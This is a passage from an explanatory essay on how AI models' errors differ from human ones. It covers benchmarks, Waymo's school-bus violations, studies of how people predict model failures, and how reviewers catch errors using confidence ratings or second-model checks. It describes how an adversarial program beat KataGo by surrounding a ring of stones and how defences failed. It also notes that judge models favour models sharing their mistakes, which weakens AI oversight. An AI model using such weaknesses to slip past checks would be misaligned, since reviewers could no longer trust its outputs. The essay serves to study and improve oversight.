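Training on similar puzzles may be part of the reason. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that AI companies have probably trained their models on large numbers of ARC-like tasks, whether or not they meant to target the test. As evidence, it reports that Gemini 3 used the test's standard numbers for colours in its reasoning, although nobody had told it what the numbers meant. Such training may make a model better at the tested kind of puzzle but not at unfamiliar ones.

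But each new version of ARC-AGI has also been harder for people. A typical puzzle took them about 30 seconds in the first version and five minutes in the second, and a game in the third took about eight minutes. Designers would have less need for longer puzzles if they could still easily find 30-second grid puzzles that the best models fail. So on this kind of task, some of the unexpected failures seem to have gone, and the newer failures were on tasks that people find less easy.

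Most models still can't do some simple things outside these tests. *DrivingBench* (Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, 2026) tested four leading models on driving a real Toyota Corolla around cones in a car park at low speed. The models saw pictures from the car's cameras and sent steering and speed commands, and the car could keep moving while they thought. GPT-6 Astra finished the course on its second attempt. Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 had up to three attempts each, and none got past the halfway point. Driving takes people some practice, unlike counting mugs, but few adult drivers would fail this course.

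Google says leading models made significant progress on *Humanity's First Exam* in the six months before its release. It is now inviting the public to submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. These submissions will keep the test difficult but make it harder to tell from the scores whether such questions are becoming rarer.

### A Go program that amateurs can beat

A determined opponent can find failures that people would not expect and that ordinary use may never reveal. KataGo is a program that plays the board game Go far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well in general.

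An adversarial program beat the Go program KataGo mainly by getting it to build a ring of connected stones and then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late to save the stones. A strong amateur learned the method and used it to beat top Go programs without help from a computer. Amateurs can see that the ring is in danger, so KataGo was failing at something that much weaker players find easy.

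KataGo is superhuman against opponents who try to play good Go, because the positions that expose its weakness hardly ever arise in their games. But it loses to players it would otherwise beat easily if they know the weakness. A failure rate from normal games therefore doesn't apply once somebody is looking for failures.

Go also provides unusually good evidence on whether such failures disappear when developers try to fix them. Tseng and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*: training on examples of the dangerous positions, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood attackers trained specifically against the defended program. Most of the successful new attacks were still variations on surrounding a ring.

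### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

Waymo's driverless taxis show that a system can make fewer serious errors than people and still make one that looks absurd. Kusano and colleagues (2025), who work for Waymo, compared its cars with human drivers over 56.7 million miles and estimated that the cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than people would have had on the same kinds of road.

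In October 2025, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, opened an investigation after a Waymo car drove around a school bus in Atlanta. The bus had stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop sign out, and children were getting off. American drivers learn to stop for these signals, which are meant to be impossible to miss. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported 19 cases of Waymo cars illegally passing its buses since the start of the school year, some of them after the company said it had made changes. Waymo recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December to correct their software.

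These records don't contradict the crash figures, because a crash rate doesn't count a car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone. A list of violations also leaves out all the miles on which nothing went wrong.

The school bus cases have the same selection problem as a test made of failures. They came to light because buses carry cameras and a driverless car passing children is news. Human drivers also illegally pass stopped school buses, tens of millions of times a year according to a national association of school transport officials, which based its estimate on one-day counts by bus drivers. To find out whether Waymo's cars do it more often, we would need to know how many stopped buses the cars met and how often human drivers pass buses on the same streets.

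## Can people foresee and catch the errors that remain?

People can foresee some of a strong model's errors, but they miss many when they guess based on what people find hard. They can catch some of the rest by checking the model's own confidence and a second model's answers.

Even professionals can do worse work when they misjudge which tasks AI does well. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, in which AI improved management consultants' work on some tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar.

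### Expecting a machine to struggle where people do

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) suggests that people judge an AI model much as they would judge another person. They assume that it has some level of ability and will do worse on tasks that humans find harder, so they take a failure on an easy task as a sign of low ability and a success on a hard one as a sign of high ability. This is sensible when judging people, since someone who can't add fractions is unlikely to be good at calculus. Dreyfuss and Raux call this reasoning *human projection* when people apply it to AI.

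The researchers tested the idea on 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82 percent right and people got 67 percent, but ChatGPT's success on a problem had no relationship to how many people failed it. The researchers then asked 222 participants to predict how a randomly chosen person would do and 911 to predict how ChatGPT would do, and paid them for accuracy.

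Both groups expected less success on problems that people find harder. Expected success fell about half as steeply for ChatGPT, so participants made some allowance for the difference, but ChatGPT's actual success did not rise or fall with human difficulty. When participants saw the result of another problem, they lowered their expectations more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and raised them more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one.

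Assuming that models struggle with the same questions as people sometimes gives roughly the right order of difficulty, though. Later models failed more often on the Dutch word puzzles that fewer people solved. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, reports that models were more accurate on questions that human experts rated as less difficult.

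The more serious problem arises when people infer how an AI will do on one kind of task from how it does on another. In a second experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux, participants made 60 choices between giving a problem to a person and giving it to an AI, and learned each time whether their choice had succeeded. People succeeded on 78 percent of the easier problems and 23 percent of the harder ones, while the AI succeeded on 66 percent of both. The best policy was to give the easier problems to a person and the harder ones to the AI. On ten problems of each kind, that would average 14.4 successes, compared with 13.2 for using the AI throughout.

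When the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, 34 percent of the 59 participants ended up giving it everything, compared with 15 percent of 58 when the researchers presented it as a nameless black box. Human projection would explain this, because someone who sees the AI beat people on hard problems will assume it also beats them on easy ones.

### From one answer to the next

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied the same kind of inference across a much wider range of subjects. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and revised their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such examples from 79 tasks, including law, mathematics and moral philosophy.

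For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. Vafa and colleagues therefore focused on pairs likely to change it, and trained a small language model, BERT, to predict when people would revise their estimates. Its predictions were fairly accurate, so people's inferences follow a pattern.

An invented example based on theirs shows how those inferences can make a more capable model worse to use. Suppose a user has ten questions each on arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. The first model can do only arithmetic. The user soon learns to ask it nothing else and gets ten right answers. The second model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The user sees it solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do all three, and gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones. The second model leaves the user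 worse off than the first if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good.

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared BERT's estimates of people's beliefs with the answers of eight models. If b is the believed chance of a right answer, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, each question contributes

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The score rewards high expectations of right answers and low expectations of wrong ones. The weight α sets how much more the wrong answers count. A user with that weight should rely on a model only if b is at least α/(1 + α), so a 99 percent threshold corresponds to α = 99. The researchers scaled the totals to lie between 0 and 1:

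| | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 scored best of the eight models at the 50 percent threshold and worst at 99 percent. This is probably because people see a strong model answer correctly more often, which raises their expectations before they see one of its errors.

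However, all eight scores at 99 percent were between 0.379 and 0.392, a range small enough to be noise. At that threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions the model got wrong, and a score of about 0.38 means that people gave the model, on average, a little over a 60 percent chance of answering them correctly. So people were about equally poor at foreseeing the errors of weak and strong models. The score also measures people's beliefs rather than their decisions, and a user who insisted on 99 percent confidence wouldn't rely on an answer that seemed 60 percent likely to be right.

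Mineault and colleagues argue more generally that people's intuitions about models mislead them because models lack the mental processes that produce human behaviour. That may be too pessimistic, because human difficulty often predicts which items models fail on. But their argument fits a case Vafa and colleagues describe, in which Llama-2 correctly tracked the players' positions in a football match and then failed on an almost identical question.

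### What people learn from a model's mistakes

Most users see more than one answer, so they can correct a bad first guess, but several newer studies suggest that they do so slowly.

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju had 240 people work with an AI on checking grammar, planning travel and answering questions about images. The AI's answers were scripted, with a different accuracy for each task. People revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as much as the evidence justified. They also carried these estimates from one task to the next. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher, even though the tasks had little in common. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) had already found that people expect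 an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing that they aren't.

Users also have fewer errors to learn from when a model is very accurate. Someone who reads 50 of model B's answers to easy cases has almost an even chance of seeing no errors.

People's reactions may also depend on how strange a mistake looks. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expectant parents real answers that missed the point of a question. One group saw answers that other parents had rated as useless as the second group's, but much less reasonable. For example, if someone asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is a more reasonable mistake than advice on baby food. Trust fell 75 percent more in the group that saw the less reasonable answers. When offered a link to the chatbot or to parenting articles, 39 percent of that group chose the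 chatbot, compared with 49 percent of the other group.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, expected a similar result but didn't find it. Their 577 participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

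The findings may differ because participants in this study saw ten results and a summary of the error rate, so they had less need to infer the tool's ability from a single strange failure. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept an unfamiliar pattern of errors if it is easy to learn, as they do with a calculator that can multiply huge numbers but can't read. A tendency to fail on simple cases is easy to learn, but Model B's 12 errors among 800 easy cases may not form any pattern that a user could learn.

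Participants bid less when the tool made more errors, but the drop was smaller than it should have been. A participant who expects success with probability p should bid p × 50 cents, so going from one error in ten to five in ten should lower the bid by 20 cents. Bids fell by only 6 cents, from 27 to 21. Participants' doubts about their own instructions to the tool may explain some of this gap, but it is also consistent with the slow revision that Biswas and colleagues found.

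*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) reports that lessons about a model's weaknesses changed people's predictions, but sometimes on the wrong questions. Participants predicted failure on 16 questions from a set about moral scenarios before the lesson but on only 3 afterwards, possibly because they had learned that models do well on a similar-sounding type of question.

We can learn more about people than about current models from these newer studies. Biswas et al. and Anthis et al. controlled the errors in their experiments, which makes the comparisons clean, but their results don't show how well people would predict the failures of a 2026 model.

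### How to spend 200 checks

Suppose a reviewer has time to check 200 of the 1,000 cases in the earlier example, and recognizes every error in the cases checked. The table shows how many errors each plan would catch on average:

| Cases checked | Model A's errors caught (of 100) | Model B's errors caught (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 hard cases | 60 | 8 |
| 150 hard, 50 easy | 47.5 | 6.8 |
| 100 hard, 100 easy | 35 | 5.5 |
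| 200 at random | 20 | 4 |

Difficulty is still a useful guide for model B. Checking the hard cases catches twice as many errors as checking at random, although it misses 12 of the 20.

The mixed plans catch fewer errors than the first plan, but they can reveal errors on easy cases. Models B and C each make 20 errors, but all of C's are on hard cases. A reviewer who checks only hard cases will find 8 of B's errors and all 20 of C's, and may wrongly conclude that B is more than twice as reliable. Checking 50 easy cases has about a 54 percent chance of revealing at least one of B's errors there. Over ten batches of this size, the reviewer would find seven or eight, enough to see that the easy cases aren't safe. Checking these easy cases means catching only about one fewer error per batch for model B, but more than 12 fewer for model A.

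The better choice also depends on how long each check takes. If a hard case takes four minutes to check and an easy one takes one minute, a reviewer with 800 minutes can check either all 200 hard cases or all 800 easy ones. Checking the hard cases would catch more of model A's errors (60 against 40), but checking the easy ones would catch more of model B's (12 against 8). Easy cases yield more of model B's errors per hour if a hard case takes more than 2.7 times as long to check as an easy one. For model A, it would have to take more than 6 times as long.

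Assuming that the reviewer recognizes every error also makes reviewing the hard cases look more effective than it is. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people often accepted wrong answers to questions they knew were hard. A reviewer who spots only half the errors on hard cases would catch 4 of B's errors there instead of 8.

### How much a model's confidence helps

Instead of guessing which answers are doubtful, a reviewer could ask the model how confident it is in each one. This helps only if the model's confidence is lower when it is wrong, and confidence can match accuracy on average without meeting that condition. If model B reported 98 percent confidence on every case, it would be perfectly *calibrated*, since it is right 98 percent of the time, but the reviewer still couldn't tell which 20 answers to check.

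*Discrimination* is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured as the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half, so 0.5 means the ratings are no help. Human difficulty can be scored the same way by treating easy cases as high confidence and hard ones as low. It scores 0.72 for model A but 0.60 for model B, so B's confidence ratings would only need to score above 0.60 to be a better guide than human difficulty.

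*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor et al., 2026) measured both properties in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The models attempted 165 GAIA tasks, which involve browsing the web and working with files, and 26 simulated customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They attempted each task five times and rated their confidence at the end.

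Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than earlier ones. So on GAIA, whose tasks are more open-ended, newer models' confidence matched their overall success rate more closely but was no better at separating their successes from their failures. Calibration and discrimination were both slightly worse on GAIA's harder tasks, although this varied between models. The better results on easier tasks are mildly encouraging for a user of model B, who needs help mainly with the easy cases.

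Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 τ-bench tasks because earlier work had found errors in 24 of the original 50. The models looked better calibrated on the corrected set. A model that is confident and right appears overconfident if the answer key is wrong, so some reports of overconfidence may partly reflect bad keys.

Kim and colleagues' study of AI-generated portraits shows a similar improvement. Some of the models they tested in June 2026 were overconfident by as much as 29 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, released by July, had an average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy. It was 8.5 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, and for Claude Fable 5 the difference was 9.3 points. Both differences were larger than any June model's, but still small enough to allow many confident errors.

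The models' explanations were less useful than their confidence ratings. Almost none of the 3,738 explanations expressed uncertainty. When models mentioned overly smooth skin, they were more accurate than usual on AI-generated portraits but 78 percentage points less accurate on real photographs. They cited smooth skin when they had decided a portrait was fake, whether or not it was, so a reviewer who found the explanation convincing would have learned little about whether the answer was right.

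People's judgments of a model's limits may sometimes be more accurate than the model's own. *SciPredict* also collected models' ratings of confidence and difficulty, and concludes that human experts identified the predictable questions much more reliably than the models did.

### When a second model checks the first

A second model can also check the first by answering the same questions, while a person reviews only the cases where the two models disagree. This misses only the errors where both models give the same wrong answer.

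*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measured how often models give the same wrong answer, using two large sets of multiple-choice results. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one set (33 percent by chance) and 42 percent of the time on the other (13 percent by chance). Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even from different companies.

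*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* reached a similar conclusion with 130 models and a different measure. The measure is a version of error consistency (κ) that accounts for which wrong answers the models gave and how much probability they assigned to each option. The researchers sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

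Faulty answer keys could account for some of this rise. When a key is wrong, two models that both gave the true answer are counted as having made the same mistake, and this distortion grows as models improve.

To see what shared errors do to a second check, suppose another model also makes 20 errors on the 1,000 cases. Suppose too that when both models are wrong, they give the same answer 60 percent of the time:

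| Share of model B's errors on which the second model is also wrong | Cases where they disagree | B's errors among them | B's errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (unrelated errors) | 39 | 19.8 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 24 | 14 | 6 |
| 90% | 11 | 9.2 | 10.8 |

The second check catches almost all of the 20 errors if the two models' errors are unrelated, but it misses 6 if the models share half their errors. Those 6 may be harder to find afterwards because the models' agreement makes them look safer.

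Even so, choosing which cases to check with a second model is far more efficient than choosing them by human difficulty. If half the errors are shared, a person would find 14 errors by checking 24 cases, whereas checking all 200 hard cases would find 8. Shared errors limit how many mistakes a second model can reveal, but it is still useful unless the two models nearly always fail together and in the same way.

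The best models of 2026 don't always make the same errors. In the portrait test, GPT-5.6 Sol made 18 errors and Claude Fable 5 made 15, with at most one in common. A person who looked only at the 31 to 33 portraits on which they disagreed would have seen at least 17 of Sol's errors. The errors overlapped so little because the two models were biased in opposite directions. Two models that both tended to answer "real" would have missed many of the same fakes.

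Essays and computer programs are harder to compare, so developers often ask the second model to judge the first one's work. *Great Models Think Alike* tested nine judges on free-text answers to thousands of questions, without showing them the answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71 percent correct and a larger Llama model 67 percent, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions.

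*Correlated Errors* found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. They underrated stronger models, because they rejected right answers to questions they would have got wrong. So a weak judge checking a strong model will miss the errors both make and flag many correct answers for a person to review.

### Do the errors people notice disappear first?

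As a model matures, its remaining errors may also increasingly be ones that people overlook. Users complain about the mistakes they notice, and developers then train models to avoid them, but this process does not correct mistakes that nobody notices.

Suppose a model makes 100 errors and users would notice 50 of them. If the next version eliminates 80 percent of the noticeable errors and 20 percent of the others, 10 errors that users would notice and 40 that they would miss remain. Both kinds are rarer, but the share that users would miss has risen from 50 to 80 percent.

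The remaining errors may be on both easy and hard cases. People may overlook errors on easy cases because they don't check the answers, and errors on hard cases because they can't tell that the answers are wrong. Developers hear about conspicuous failures on easy questions, such as miscounting the letters in "strawberry". If the selection argument is right, these well-known alien failures will disappear quickly, while less noticeable ones will remain, along with plausible errors on hard questions.

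Some evidence supports parts of the argument. The parents who saw unreasonable answers lost more trust than those who saw equally useless but reasonable ones, so developers have a commercial reason to fix the strange mistakes first. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration and safety had improved noticeably across model generations, while discrimination and consistency between attempts had improved little. They take this as a sign that developers had deliberately worked on the first two. If so, developers' attention affects what improves, but they didn't compare errors that users notice with errors users miss.

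Some evidence counts against this argument. In July 2026, some chatbots still recommended walking to the car wash, months after the question had become well known, so even a famous error can persist. Developers also train and test models on questions with known answers, where software can detect mistakes even if no user would notice them. The argument should therefore apply most strongly to work without an answer key, such as advice, summaries and long reports.

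To test the selection argument directly, experts would check a random sample of answers from successive versions of a model, including answers that nobody had complained about. Ordinary users would then see the wrong answers, mixed with right ones, and say which they would have accepted. If the argument is right, errors that users catch should fall by a larger factor from one version to the next than errors they miss. If both kinds fell by the same factor, the argument would be wrong for that model. If the errors users catch did fall faster, they might just be easier to fix. To rule that out, researchers could compare reported errors with equally obvious ones that nobody happened to report.
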